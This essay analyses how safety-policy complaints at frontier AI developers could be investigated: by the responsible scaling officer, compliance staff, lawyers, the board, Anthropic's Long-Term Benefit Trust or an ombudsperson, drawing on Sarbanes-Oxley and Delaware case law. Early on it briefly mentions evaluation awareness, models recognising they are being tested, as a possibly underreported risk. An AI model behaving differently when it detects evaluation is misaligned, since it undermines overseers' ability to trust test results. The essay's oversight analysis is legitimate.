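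Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, could prompt a complaint that the RSO is poorly placed to investigate. The report argues that the models it covers are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is in a test, may be more common than Anthropic believes. Suppose a researcher who worked on those tests thinks the report plays down the signs of evaluation awareness she saw. She can allege noncompliance, because the RSP commits Anthropic to Risk Reports that are "direct, candid, and informative". By default, the RSO would investigate her complaint, even though the RSO and the CEO have already judged the report adequate.

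The power to interpret the RSP may matter even more, because several of Anthropic's duties begin only when the company determines something. For example, it must publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose certain risks well beyond those it has already analysed in public. Suppose an employee thinks the company should have reached that conclusion in June, and by August it still hasn't. She cannot say it missed the deadline, because the 30 days have not begun. She can argue that Anthropic put off the determination in bad faith, or that the RSP implies a duty to make it promptly, but the RSO is responsible for interpreting whether either would breach the RSP.

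The RSP now has fewer rules that are as easy to check as the deadline Anthropic missed by three days in 2024. Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026 to rely less on fixed lists of safeguards and more on arguments that the risk is acceptable. It also describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public goals rather than hard commitments. There may be good reasons for this, since a fixed list can quickly become outdated, but a more flexible framework makes an investigation into a breach depend more on how the investigator interprets it.

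### Should the RSO investigate?

The RSO is a strong choice for simple complaints. The RSO knows which tests the framework requires and why, and can act on evidence in the logs. If the engineer reports on a Friday that the team tested the wrong version, and the release is on Monday, the RSO can withhold approval over the weekend. A compliance officer would have to persuade someone else to do so.

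The RSO's involvement in a decision is not always a reason to doubt the investigation either. If the testers falsely told the RSO that they had tested the final version, they misled the RSO as well. An RSO who approved a release because of a test has a strong reason to find out whether the test was done as described. The RSO may still be embarrassed if people ask why they didn't check, but that is probably a weaker pressure than having to admit to a bad decision.

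The conflict is much worse when the responsible scaling officer made the disputed decision with the right facts. Even an honest officer can be a poor judge of their own decision, since the arguments that convinced them the first time will probably convince them again. Everyone else may also think the finding is sound, because few people at the company have as much authority on what the responsible scaling policy means.

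A complaint about resources has the same problem. If the testing team says it skipped a test because it had too few people, the RSO is partly responsible for fixing the shortage, because the RSO oversees whether the company has put enough resources into the RSP. An RSO investigating that complaint would have to consider whether the team or the RSO's own oversight was at fault.

Staff also have to be willing to use the channel. When the RSO is also the chief science officer, as Kaplan was in December, a researcher may be complaining to the most senior person in her field at the company, whose opinion could affect her career for years. An anonymous form offers little protection in a small team.

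### What compliance staff bring

Compliance staff don't design the tests or argue for a particular reading of the results, so they have less reason to defend those judgements. They are also used to the routine parts of a case, such as logging it, limiting who sees it, checking for conflicts of interest and following up with people who don't reply. A busy chief scientist may do these badly even with good intentions.

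Legal and compliance staff often can't tell whether a complaint matters. An engineer's report might consist of two version numbers and a sentence about further training. A biologist on the testing team would find it precise, but a generalist may think it too vague to pursue. OpenAI warns staff that it may be unable to investigate a misconduct report that is too vague, so someone technical should read any report that seems vague before Compliance drops it.

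AIWI views OpenAI's Compliance team favourably but cautiously. It had criticised the 2024 policy because the Legal team controlled the process, and it counts this among the three of five critical problems that OpenAI at least partly fixed, since Compliance was given a larger role in 2026. But AIWI found it unclear how independent the team is from Legal, HR and the executives, and noted that the policy gives employees who disagree with the outcome no appeal and no direct route to the SSC. For these reasons AIWI thought well-informed insiders might avoid the channel, especially for complaints about senior leaders or catastrophic risks.

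AIWI's assessment of OpenAI was preliminary, and AIWI had discussed its criticisms with the company beforehand. It has not examined Anthropic's choice of the RSO in the same way. In a December 2025 commentary, AIWI praised Anthropic for publishing a policy without pressure from a regulator or a scandal, and for promising to monitor how well the policy works, but it judged only Anthropic's openness and left the quality of the system for later.

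In the appendix to its policy for EU countries, OpenAI designates Compliance as the "impartial function" that the Whistleblower Directive requires. But the team's impartiality depends on details the policy leaves out, such as who can appoint or dismiss its head.

The US Justice Department offers useful questions about this in its *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), which guides prosecutors in deciding whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek. The department asks whether the people responsible for compliance have enough seniority, resources and autonomy from management, for example through direct access to the board or its audit committee. It also asks who decides compliance officers' pay and dismissal, whether senior managers attend those officers' meetings with directors, and whether the company has ever stopped or changed a deal because compliance staff objected.

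Most of the guidance's questions carry over easily to AI safety, although it was not written for that purpose and a breach of SB 53 leads to a civil penalty, not a prosecution. At a frontier developer, the equivalent of a stopped deal would be a release that the company delayed because Compliance had an unresolved report about it. If a company's compliance team has never delayed anything, the board should find out whether the company has had no serious complaints or the team is weak.

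The guidance also includes questions about whether compliance staff can get the data they need and how their resources compare with those in the rest of the company. If compliance staff have to ask the testing team for its logs, they depend on the people they are checking. For a company that spends billions of dollars training models, two or three engineers in Compliance who can read those logs would be a small expense.

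### Lawyers, privilege and the Upjohn warning

Companies often treat legal and compliance as one function, and in some the head of compliance reports to the general counsel. But the difference between the two matters to an employee who complains. Lawyers have skills that an investigation needs, such as preserving documents, interviewing witnesses and recognising when a lapse has become an offence.

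AIWI quotes a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, that company lawyers "are required to act in the best interest of the company, not the whistleblower". The center advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those that a legal department handles. Its description of the lawyers' position is fair, but its general advice is probably too strong, since a company can fix a skipped test faster than any regulator can.

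Attorney-client privilege lets a client refuse to disclose confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice. The leading American case on how it works inside companies is *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). After accountants found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug company, had paid government officials to win business, Upjohn's general counsel sent managers a questionnaire about such payments, and he and outside lawyers interviewed employees. The tax authorities later demanded the answers. The Supreme Court held that the privilege covered what employees had told the lawyers, including those well below the top of the company, because Upjohn needed the information to get legal advice.

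The privilege belonged to Upjohn, however, not to the employees. Company lawyers therefore begin an interview with what is now called an Upjohn warning. They explain that they represent the company, not the employee, that the conversation is privileged, and that the company alone controls the privilege. The company may later disclose what the employee said to others, including the government, without asking her. The lawyers usually also ask her to keep the conversation confidential.

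In such an interview, the engineer might explain the mismatch between the versions and add that she signed the test summary before she noticed it. The company could pass that admission to a regulator or use it in deciding whether to discipline her, and she could not object on the ground of privilege. Nor could she publish the lawyers' notes to show that she warned them. She could still tell the Attorney General which version the team tested, because the Court in *Upjohn* also held that privilege protects communications and not the underlying facts. An employee who hears the warning for the first time may not realise she can still do this, so the interviewer should tell her.

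Privilege can cover an investigation that lawyers direct but others mostly carry out. In *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014), a former employee of a military contractor claimed that it had overcharged the US government and taken kickbacks in Iraq, and he sought the records of its internal investigations. A trial judge ordered the company to hand them over, reasoning that regulations and company policy required the investigations anyway. A federal appeals court in Washington disagreed, holding that privilege applied as long as obtaining legal advice was one of the significant purposes, even though non-lawyers had done many of the interviews on the lawyers' behalf. Courts in California tend to look for the main purpose instead, so the same records might not be privileged there.

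The choice of investigator therefore affects what others can learn. If the RSO investigates the engineer's complaint as part of running the RSP, with no lawyer involved, the finding is probably not privileged. Even with the same evidence and conclusion, the finding may well be privileged if the general counsel asks the RSO to investigate so that the lawyers can advise on SB 53.

The board can normally read a privileged finding because it acts for the company, but a shareholder who believes the directors ignored a warning, a journalist, or the engineer herself would usually have no right to see it, and the company could resist giving it to a court. AIWI raises the same concern about retaliation cases, because OpenAI hasn't ruled out claiming privilege over discussions of a report. To prove retaliation, an employee usually has to show who knew about her complaint before she lost her job, and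 the evidence may be in messages to lawyers.

This could also weaken SB 53's rule against misleading statements. Suppose a company's lawyers privately conclude that it hasn't followed its framework, and three weeks later the company announces that it has. The lawyers' conclusion would be the best evidence that the announcement was not made in good faith, but it would be privileged. The company would usually have to waive the privilege to use the investigation in its own defence, but it could choose not to use it.

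Privilege has a legitimate purpose, because a company that expects its opponents to read every finding may investigate less, or write its conclusions so cautiously that nobody learns from them. The Court in *Upjohn* worried that without privilege, companies would find it harder to get candid advice on how to obey the law. The same concern applies to safety, because a company needs to hear blunt conclusions about its own tests.

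A sensible compromise is to write two documents. The investigator, as part of running the framework, records which version the team tested, who knew, and whether this breached the framework. The lawyers write separate, privileged advice on the legal consequences. The company can then show the factual record to an auditor, a regulator or the engineer without exposing the advice. This gives up some protection in court, so the company's lawyers will often argue against it. The board should decide before a complaint arrives, when nobody yet knows whom it would embarrass.

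### Giving compliance the file and a technical officer the investigation

Anthropic's arrangement is close to a combined model in which compliance staff keep the case file and a technical officer investigates. It seems meant to combine the compliance staff's knowledge of procedure with the officer's technical understanding.

This arrangement should work well for the engineer's complaint, provided that the RSO did not know about the mismatch. The case manager logs the report, sets a date for a reply, and notices if the RSO forgets. The RSO compares the version numbers, decides whether the framework required a new test, and has one run if so. The RSO also doesn't control the record, so the board's quarterly update doesn't depend on whether the RSO thought the report worth mentioning.

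The researcher's complaint about the Risk Report is harder to investigate. A case manager needs no technical knowledge to see that the RSO approved the report, and can ask whether the RSO looked at the test results again before rejecting the complaint. But if the RSO replies that the signs of evaluation awareness were too weak to mention, the case manager cannot tell whether that is true, so a complete file could still contain a wrong finding.

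In the combined model, compliance should therefore decide who investigates and be able to take a case away from the responsible scaling officer (RSO) without the RSO's consent. The investigator should give written reasons, including any interpretation of the framework that the finding depends on. If the investigator finds no breach, a second technical person who had no part in the decision should read those reasons and the evidence. The head of compliance should not report to the technical officer or to anyone else who approves releases.

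One drawback of these additions is that a suitable second reader may be hard to find. In a narrow field such as testing models for biological weapons risks, everyone qualified at the company may have worked on the release, in which case it would have to find a reader elsewhere.

The RSO may investigate complaints that someone else broke a rule or supplied false information, but should not investigate complaints that dispute the RSO's own judgement or reading of the RSP. Excluding the RSO from every case that touches a decision the RSO approved would be impractical, because that includes most cases about important models. When a complaint disputes the RSO's own judgement or reading of the RSP, the RSO should be a witness who explains the decision to the investigator and hands over the evidence behind it. If an investigation of someone else's lapse turns up signs that the RSO knew about it,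 compliance should reassign the case at once.

OpenAI already has half of this model, since Compliance holds the file and consults experts. For complaints of noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could appoint one of those experts to investigate, with access to the logs and a duty to make a written finding. A member of the SAG would know the framework best but may have advised on the release in question. It would be better to choose someone with similar training who had no part in the release, and to let the SAG explain its advice.

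## Sending complaints to the board or to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

A board of directors can overrule any executive who mishandles a complaint, including the chief executive. But directors work part-time and get most of their information about the company from management. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects most of the company's directors but doesn't manage any of its operations.

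### Three roles for a board

A company that promises to involve its board in safety complaints could mean several things. Employees might send complaints directly to a director. The staff handling a complaint might escalate it to the board because it is serious or they can't resolve it. Or the board might oversee a process that other people run, checking that reports get answers without deciding individual cases.

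| | Direct recipient? | Place of escalation? | Overseer of the process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Audit Committee | No | Possibly, for serious misconduct allegations | Not in the policy |
| OpenAI's SSC | No | Possibly, for safety concerns | Not in the policy |
| Anthropic's board | Guaranteed only when the report concerns the RSO's conduct | Yes, for substantiated reports that involve a material safety risk | Partly, through quarterly updates |

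Both of OpenAI's committees depend on somebody else to decide which complaints reach them. OpenAI lists seven places to take a misconduct report, from an employee's own manager to the Integrity Line, but directors are not among them. It also gives no example of a complaint that must go to either committee. Compliance could follow the policy exactly for years without sending the directors anything, although SB 53 separately requires quarterly reports to them.

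Compliance decides whether the SSC hears an employee's complaint, which makes poor use of the committee. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general said the SSC could require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the model met the company's own release thresholds. An employee who thinks a permitted release is reckless needs to reach someone with that power.

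Anthropic's board is entitled to more information, but it may come late. If the RSO investigates a report and wrongly dismisses it, the directors first learn of it in a quarterly update. For example, if the engineer reports the mismatched biology test in the first week of January and the RSO rejects her report, the board might not hear about it until April, long after the release.

Both companies could fix this by giving a board committee, before each model release, a list of every noncompliance report on that model that is still open or that someone closed without a second opinion. This would take little work, since the list would usually be empty.

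Some employees reach directors without any formal channel. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired, says he worked with its executives and board on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning comprehensible, according to the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026). Knowing the directors did not prevent his dismissal, whatever the reason for it, and most engineers don't know any directors.

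### The audit-committee model

American companies already have a board-run system for complaints about accounting, which Congress created after two scandals. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice president at the energy company Enron, warned its chief executive, Kenneth Lay, that its accounting might bring the company down. Lay asked Enron's usual law firm to look into it, although the firm had worked on some of the deals that worried her. The lawyers saw no need for a wider investigation, and Enron went bankrupt that December.

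The following June, Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit at the telephone company WorldCom, found suspicious entries in its accounts. The chief financial officer asked her to postpone her audit. She went instead to the chair of the board's audit committee, and within about two weeks the company had fired the chief financial officer and disclosed $3.8 billion in false accounting.

Two cases are weak evidence, and Cooper had the advantage of being an auditor with access to the figures. But she also complained to a director who could act without the executives' approval, whereas Watkins complained to an executive who had a stake in the outcome.

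The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law in July 2002. Under section 301, a company can list its shares on an American exchange only if its board has an audit committee that meets certain conditions:

- Its members are directors who take no other fees from the company and are not otherwise affiliated with it.
- It sets up procedures for receiving, keeping and dealing with complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing.
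- Those procedures let employees submit concerns about questionable accounting or auditing confidentially and anonymously.
- It can hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must pay for them.

The audit committee doesn't have to read every complaint. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, left the details of the procedures to each company, and many use an outside hotline and have compliance staff or internal auditors sort the complaints. Under Section 301, management may run the process from day to day, but only the committee can change how it works.

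Most of this would also work well for safety complaints. A board safety committee could approve the complaints procedure, decide which cases must come to it, and have read-only access to the case file. It could also have its own budget for outside investigators. That budget may be the most valuable of these, because without it, directors who suspect that an internal finding is wrong have to ask the people who made it to check again.

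Other parts of the audit committee model would carry over less well. Accountants work to detailed published standards, and an outside auditor checks the accounts every year whether or not anyone complains. There are no equally settled standards for deciding whether an AI model's tests were good enough. A listed company must also disclose whether its audit committee includes a financial expert, and if not, why not. A safety committee would need an equivalent expert who can interpret capability tests. Far fewer people can do that, and many of them work for AI developers or hold shares in them.

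Safety complaints can also be more urgent than accounting complaints, because some of the harm can't be undone. A company can restate last quarter's accounts if it finds a mistake, but withdrawing a model doesn't take back what users have already learned from it, and nobody can recall model weights after a thief has copied them. A safety committee therefore needs a way to deal with complaints between meetings, such as letting its chair ask the company to delay a release by a few days.

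### What a stock-market listing would change

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public. It began presenting the offering to investors on 10 November, according to its *Announcements*. Once its shares trade on an exchange, section 301 applies, but only to complaints about accounting and auditing. The engineer would gain no new right to have the complaint about the biology test reach a director.

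The Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story republished by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Such companies don't need an independent nominating committee, and Anthropic's includes its president, Daniela Amodei. The exemption doesn't cover the audit committee, whose members must all be independent after a transition period of up to a year. If Anthropic goes public, a complaint about its revenue figures would therefore have stricter legal guarantees than a complaint about a test for bioweapons risk.

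A listing would also give staff a new legal protection. Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley forbids public companies to retaliate against employees who report, even just to a supervisor, what they reasonably believe is securities fraud or a breach of SEC rules. If a listed company told investors that it follows its safety framework, and the engineer knew that it had skipped a required test, she could report the statement as misleading. She wouldn't have to be one of SB 53's covered employees, although a court might ask whether she reasonably believed that investors would care about one test. An employee who thinks a lawful release is too dangerous would gain much less protection, unless the company had told investors something false about the danger.

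Shareholders would also gain some power. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a Delaware company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Shareholders can sue over that balance only if they own at least 2% of the company, which would be $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation Reuters mentions. Once the company is listed, $2 million worth of shares is enough, so a modest pension fund could bring a case that only a giant investor could bring today. The case would still be hard to win, since Delaware courts defer to informed directors who had no personal interest in the decision.

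OpenAI is also private, and its policy already mentions an Audit Committee that staff may notify. If OpenAI listed its shares, section 301 would require that committee to set the procedures for accounting complaints. OpenAI would have to give the SSC the same role for safety complaints voluntarily.

### What Delaware law expects directors to find out

Directors of Delaware companies, listed or not, already have a duty to keep themselves informed about some dangers. The duty applies at Anthropic and at OpenAI's operating company, both Delaware public benefit corporations. It comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that paid some $250 million after the government accused it of paying doctors for referrals. Shareholders said the directors should have noticed. The court approved a settlement and explained that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company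 has a system for getting them the information they need.

Shareholders find it very hard to hold directors liable under this duty. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors are liable only if they completely failed to set up a reporting system, or set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. Directors who set up a mediocre system and monitored it are therefore not liable. For two decades, shareholders almost always lost these cases.

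*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made them easier to bring. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A lower court dismissed the shareholders' claim because the company had food-safety manuals, audits and government inspections. The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the board had to make its own effort to monitor it. The shareholders alleged that:

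- no board committee dealt with food safety;
- management had no set procedure for telling the board about food-safety reports;
- the board had no regular schedule for discussing the subject;
- management received alarming test results in the years before the deaths, and the board's minutes contained no sign that the directors had heard about them.

Blue Bell's managers had safety procedures, but the board failed because it relied on those managers to decide what to pass on. A frontier AI developer could have the same problem even with a busy compliance team, a diligent RSO and a good complaints form.

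*In re Boeing* (2021) more directly concerns the handling of complaints. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the audit committee concentrated on financial risks, and that the board had no regular way to learn of safety concerns that employees raised internally. The judge let the case proceed on both grounds in *Stone*. On the second, she found it fair to infer that the directors had treated the first crash as a public image problem and had accepted management's assurances about the aircraft. The case settled for $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to add a director with safety experience and to create an ombudsperson programme for some of its staff.

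The rulings in *Marchand* and *Boeing* came at an early stage, when a court assumes that the shareholders' allegations are true, and both cases settled before trial, so neither established that the directors did anything wrong. Still, boards and their lawyers take the rulings seriously, and the rulings give a usable list of what to have in place: a committee responsible for safety, a regular slot on the board's agenda, a rule on what management must report to the board, and minutes that record the discussion.

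Board minutes have become more important since March 2025, when Delaware narrowed the records that shareholders can usually inspect before they sue. Shareholders now get mainly formal board papers, so a board that discusses a safety complaint only in unminuted phone calls may later appear never to have discussed it.

### How far the duty reaches at an AI company

A court would probably treat model safety as mission critical at a frontier developer, since almost everything the company sells depends on its models. But it might not treat every safety complaint as a warning the directors must act on. Delaware judges have mostly applied the duty where a company was breaking the law. In the *Citigroup* case (2009), shareholders blamed the bank's directors for ignoring signs of trouble in the mortgage market, and the court refused to hold them liable for misjudging a business risk. In 2022, a judge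 dismissed a similar claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach its customers. He accepted that cybersecurity was critical to its business, but the shareholders had not shown that the company broke any law or that the directors acted in bad faith.

Because of SB 53, a report that the company skipped a required test now alleges a breach of law, so directors who knowingly ignore it are closer to *Boeing* than to *Citigroup*. Legislators may not have intended this effect on directors. A risk-judgement complaint about a lawful release concerns something that looks more like the business risk in *Citigroup*. Directors who read such a complaint, discuss it and decide to go ahead would almost certainly not be liable, even if the release turned out badly.

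Some executives have the same duty. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court held that officers must report warning signs in their own area to their superiors. An RSO or head of compliance who counts as an officer might therefore be personally liable for deliberately hiding a serious report from the board. Few people in those jobs are likely to know this, so the board should tell them.

An employee shouldn't rely on this law to get a complaint heard. Shareholders bring these cases on the company's behalf, usually after a disaster, and any money goes to the company, not to the people the model harmed. The law pushes directors to have a channel to the board but does very little to make it a good one. A developer with a safety committee and quarterly updates has probably done enough to avoid liability for having no system at all, even if the updates contain little detail.

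### How much a board can do with a complaint

Even a well-informed board has little time to spend on complaints. According to Reuters, Anthropic's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. A drug-company executive knows a good deal about product safety and reports of harm, but neither man made his career in AI, and neither could reasonably be expected to judge whether three weeks of further training invalidated a biology test. They would have to ask someone, and the people best placed to answer work for the executives whose decision is in question.

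Directors may also be reluctant to disagree with the people they sit beside. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a director, and his sister Daniela chairs the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Sam Altman is a director of OpenAI. A chief executive on the board is normal, and it has one benefit for complaints: the directors can question him directly. But he usually knows more than anyone else in the room, and a complaint that reaches the full board reaches him too. Daniela Amodei's seat on the nominating committee adds to this, because such committees commonly recommend which directors sit on which committees. (Complaints against a director or the chief executive need their own rules.)

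Complaints should not ordinarily go to the board. If employees sent every safety worry to the directors, two part-time committee members would have to sort misunderstandings from emergencies, which a case manager can do better. A committee is much more useful when it receives a short file with the facts, the investigator's reasons and any dissent, and has to answer one question, such as whether to delay a release. Even directors without technical training can notice that the investigator works for the person who made the disputed decision.

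The White House has also encouraged boards to take on a safety role. On 29 September 2026, leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its terms cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). None of those terms is specifically about staff complaints, so a company could keep its promise with a committee that reads the auditor's reports but never receives complaints from employees.

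The accord is also voluntary. Koch and his co-authors criticize it, arguing that companies left to police themselves share only what they want to. They point out that OpenAI fired the three researchers two days after signing. Requiring companies to report every complaint to a board committee could answer part of that criticism, since management would no longer choose what the directors see. The companies that signed could add this requirement without anyone's permission.

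### What the Trust can do

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may put the public interest ahead of profit. But Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form does not make them accountable to anyone except shareholders. Anthropic therefore created the Trust, which gives the power to elect some directors to people who would not profit from the company's success.

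The Trust has places for five trustees, with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Anthropic chose the first trustees in 2023. Under the original rules, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so neither shareholders nor executives vote on who joins. The Trust's chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health.

The Trust's main power comes from a special class of share, now called Class T. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes this arrangement as the foundation of the design. The share carries no right to profits. It lets the trustees elect and remove the Class T directors, who fill a majority of the board's authorised seats, according to *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, an NDTV Profit article on the prospectus. The seven co-founders jointly hold another special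 share that carries 50.1% of the votes in elections for the remaining directors.

The trustees cannot dismiss anyone below the board. In TheWrap's 2023 article *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, an Anthropic spokesperson said the Trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee. The Trust elected only one of the five directors at the time, but the spokesperson said this would remain true once it elected three. The trustees would have to persuade the directors to dismiss someone, or replace them with directors who would. The trustees also cannot give the directors orders, because directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders.

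The RSP gives the Trust more than elections. The trustees receive each Risk Report and must sometimes approve it, and the board consults them before changing the RSP. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must also do the following:

- brief the trustees regularly on model training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses;
- send them the feedback that staff gave on each Risk Report;
- commission an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report if they ask for one, and get their approval for the choice of reviewers.

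Anthropic added the outside reviews and the regular briefings in version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April, according to its log of updates. But under version 2.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2024) promised to share a decision to deploy a model, and the report behind it, with the board and the Trust "before moving forward". Under version 3.4, it now promises to share Risk Reports promptly after approval, and it publishes them every few months instead of with each release. A model can therefore be in use before the trustees have read the full case for it, although the briefings may give them earlier warning.

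Neither Anthropic's noncompliance policy of February 2026 nor version 3.4 of its RSP, from July, names the Trust as a recipient of complaints. NDTV Profit's account of the October prospectus describes only the Trust's powers over board elections. So far no public document seems to name the trustees as recipients, or to promise them the quarterly updates on complaints that the board receives.

### Should employees be able to complain to the Trust?

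The best argument for sending complaints to the Trust is that its trustees have no financial stake. Every executive and most employees stand to lose money if a complaint delays a release, and at a company about to sell shares to the public they could lose a great deal. The trustees can also replace directors who ignored a warning, which no ombudsperson or compliance officer can do. And they have a regular public platform, because Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) closes with a commentary from the Trust, and the company plans to publish such a report every year.

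Suppose, though, that the engineer writes to the chair of the Trust about her biology test on the Friday before a Monday release. The RSO could settle the matter over the weekend, but the chair has no access to the logs, no known staff who could read them for him, and no power to order a rerun of the test. He can ask Anthropic, which probably means asking the RSO or the CEO, or he can call a director. If the company ignores him, his strongest response is to remove directors from the board, which would be far out of proportion to a question about two version numbers.

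Five trustees is also very few. The Trust had shrunk to three members by the middle of 2024, after two of the original five left, including Paul Christiano, the founder of a technical AI safety group. The remaining trustees were capable, but none had a technical background in AI. After the October filing, the blogger thezvi similarly concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

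He also reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees join them. If he is right, the trustees' power is weakest in the cases where staff would most want it used. The founders include the chief executive, the president and Jared Kaplan, who was the RSO in December 2025, so a serious complaint about management would quite likely be about one of them. Needing employees' votes offers some protection, since staff who agreed with the complaint could refuse to vote with the founders.

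The trustees are much better placed to deal with the researcher who thinks a Risk Report played down signs of evaluation awareness. Her complaint is about a document they receive and sometimes have to approve, and it is less urgent than one about a release on Monday. They can also ask for an outside review of the section she objects to, in private if they prefer. The reviewers would be close to the investigators she needs, because the RSP requires them to have no financial interest in Anthropic and treats knowing how such tests can mislead as particularly important.

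An outside review would still be more limited than an investigation. Reviewers get the report with few redactions, and Anthropic expects to spend some time answering their questions, but the RSP doesn't guarantee them test logs or interviews with staff. They could spot weak reasoning in the report but miss that someone left out a result. Anthropic could fix this by letting the Trust extend a review to the evidence behind a disputed passage.

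Employees should therefore be able to complain to the Trust only when they think a Risk Report is misleading or its public version omits too much for an outsider to judge the risk. The RSP already allows the Trust to decide by itself that a public version omits too much, and for the most capable models that decision triggers a compulsory outside review. Anthropic notes that employees who have read the unredacted report can raise concerns about such omissions, but it doesn't tell them to write to the trustees.

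For everything else, the trustees need to know whether the board is doing its job. They elect most of the directors, and a director's record on safety complaints is relevant to whether that director should keep the seat. Sending the trustees the same quarterly update as the board would take Anthropic little extra work.

Until then, a researcher at Anthropic has one indirect way to reach the trustees. The company asks for internal feedback while it is drafting a Risk Report, and must send that feedback to the board and the Trust along with the approved report. If she submits a written objection then, the trustees should see it without her having to accuse anyone. However, she has to know about the problem before the CEO and the RSO approve the report, and nobody has promised that a trustee will reply.

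## Using an ombudsperson or another independent party

Directors and trustees can put pressure on management, but they need someone else to examine the evidence. An ombudsperson might do that without answering to the executives whose decisions are in question, and so might the outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit in the autumn of 2026. How much either could do depends on the terms of their appointment, which are hard to infer from the title "ombudsperson".

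### Two kinds of ombudsperson

Sweden's parliament created the original ombudsman in 1809 to investigate complaints against officials, and many countries have copied the office. This classical type of ombudsman can typically demand documents, question witnesses and publish findings, but can only recommend a remedy.

An organisational ombudsperson works inside a company or university, listens to staff in confidence, explains their options and tells senior management about patterns. *What Do Organizational Ombuds Do* defines the ombudsperson as a senior manager whom the employer designates as an independent neutral and who reports to the highest possible level. The profession is about fifty years old and growing. Rowe and MacAllister (2025) cite an estimate of at least one new appointment a week.

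Many ombudspersons follow the standards of the International Ombuds Association, which are based on independence, impartiality, informality and confidentiality (MacAllister, *Comparison Table for IOA Standards of Practice*, 2022). Under an older version, from when the group was called the International Ombudsman Association, telling an ombudsperson something does not count as telling the company. That version also says an ombudsperson may not hold any post that the employer has designated to receive formal notice.

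Ombudspersons don't conduct formal investigations either. The International Ombuds Association's own ombudsperson, who follows its standards, has no authority to investigate formally or determine facts, according to *IOA's Ombuds Program*. Stanford Medicine's *Ethical Standards* is slightly looser, since it lets an ombudsperson agree to investigate but requires them to record this as an exception to the role. The association put a final draft of revised standards out for comment until July 2026 but described the review as a clarification, so these limits have probably survived.

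A company that appoints an organisational ombudsperson still needs an investigator. Staff may not realise this, since the American Bar Association (2004) warned that people who go to an ombuds office may not know what to expect from it.

A private company can also appoint an ombudsman who does investigate. BP's American arm did so in 2006, after an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and a corroded pipeline spilled oil in Alaska. It chose Stanley Sporkin, a retired federal judge, whose office investigated workers' safety complaints. In 2010 his deputy confirmed that the office had substantiated a contractor's concern about missing engineering documents for an oil platform in the Gulf of Mexico. Federal investigators later found no grounds for suspending the platform's operations. Both conclusions could be right, because missing paperwork can break a rule without making a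 platform dangerous. An ombudsman at an AI company would often have to judge separately whether a rule was broken and whether there is a danger.

### The engineer visits each kind

Suppose the engineer takes the mismatched biology test to an organisational ombudsperson on the Thursday before a Monday release. The ombudsperson may take notes, but he keeps them from management and later destroys them. He explains that she could tell her manager, use the anonymous channel or write to the Attorney General. If she agrees, he might also make informal inquiries, as ombuds offices at the University of California do. For example, he could ask the head of testing how the team makes sure it tests the final version of a model. That question might be enough to get the test rerun by Friday.

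If it doesn't, the company still has no formal complaint. No case manager opens a file, SB 53's monthly updates don't begin, and the directors don't see the concern in their quarterly disclosures. The release can go ahead on Monday, and the company can truthfully say it has no report of a problem. The association's 2009 standards let an ombudsperson break confidence when there appeared to be an imminent risk of serious harm and no other reasonable option. But the ombudsperson had to make that judgment alone, and few could tell whether three weeks of further training created such a risk.

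An ombudsperson is more useful if four people from different teams come to them within a month with similar worries about rushed tests. The ombudsperson can then tell the chief executive or the board that staff doubt the testing and are afraid to say so. The compliance team's figures would not show this, because none of the four filed a report.

An ombudsman with BP-style powers would open a file at once. Her report to him would count as received by the company if its policy named his office as a recipient. He would get the two version numbers from the logs, ask the team lead why they differ, and write a finding for the board. More people would learn of the complaint this way. He would also have to persuade someone else, such as the chair of the board's safety committee, to pause a release, unless the company had given him that power.

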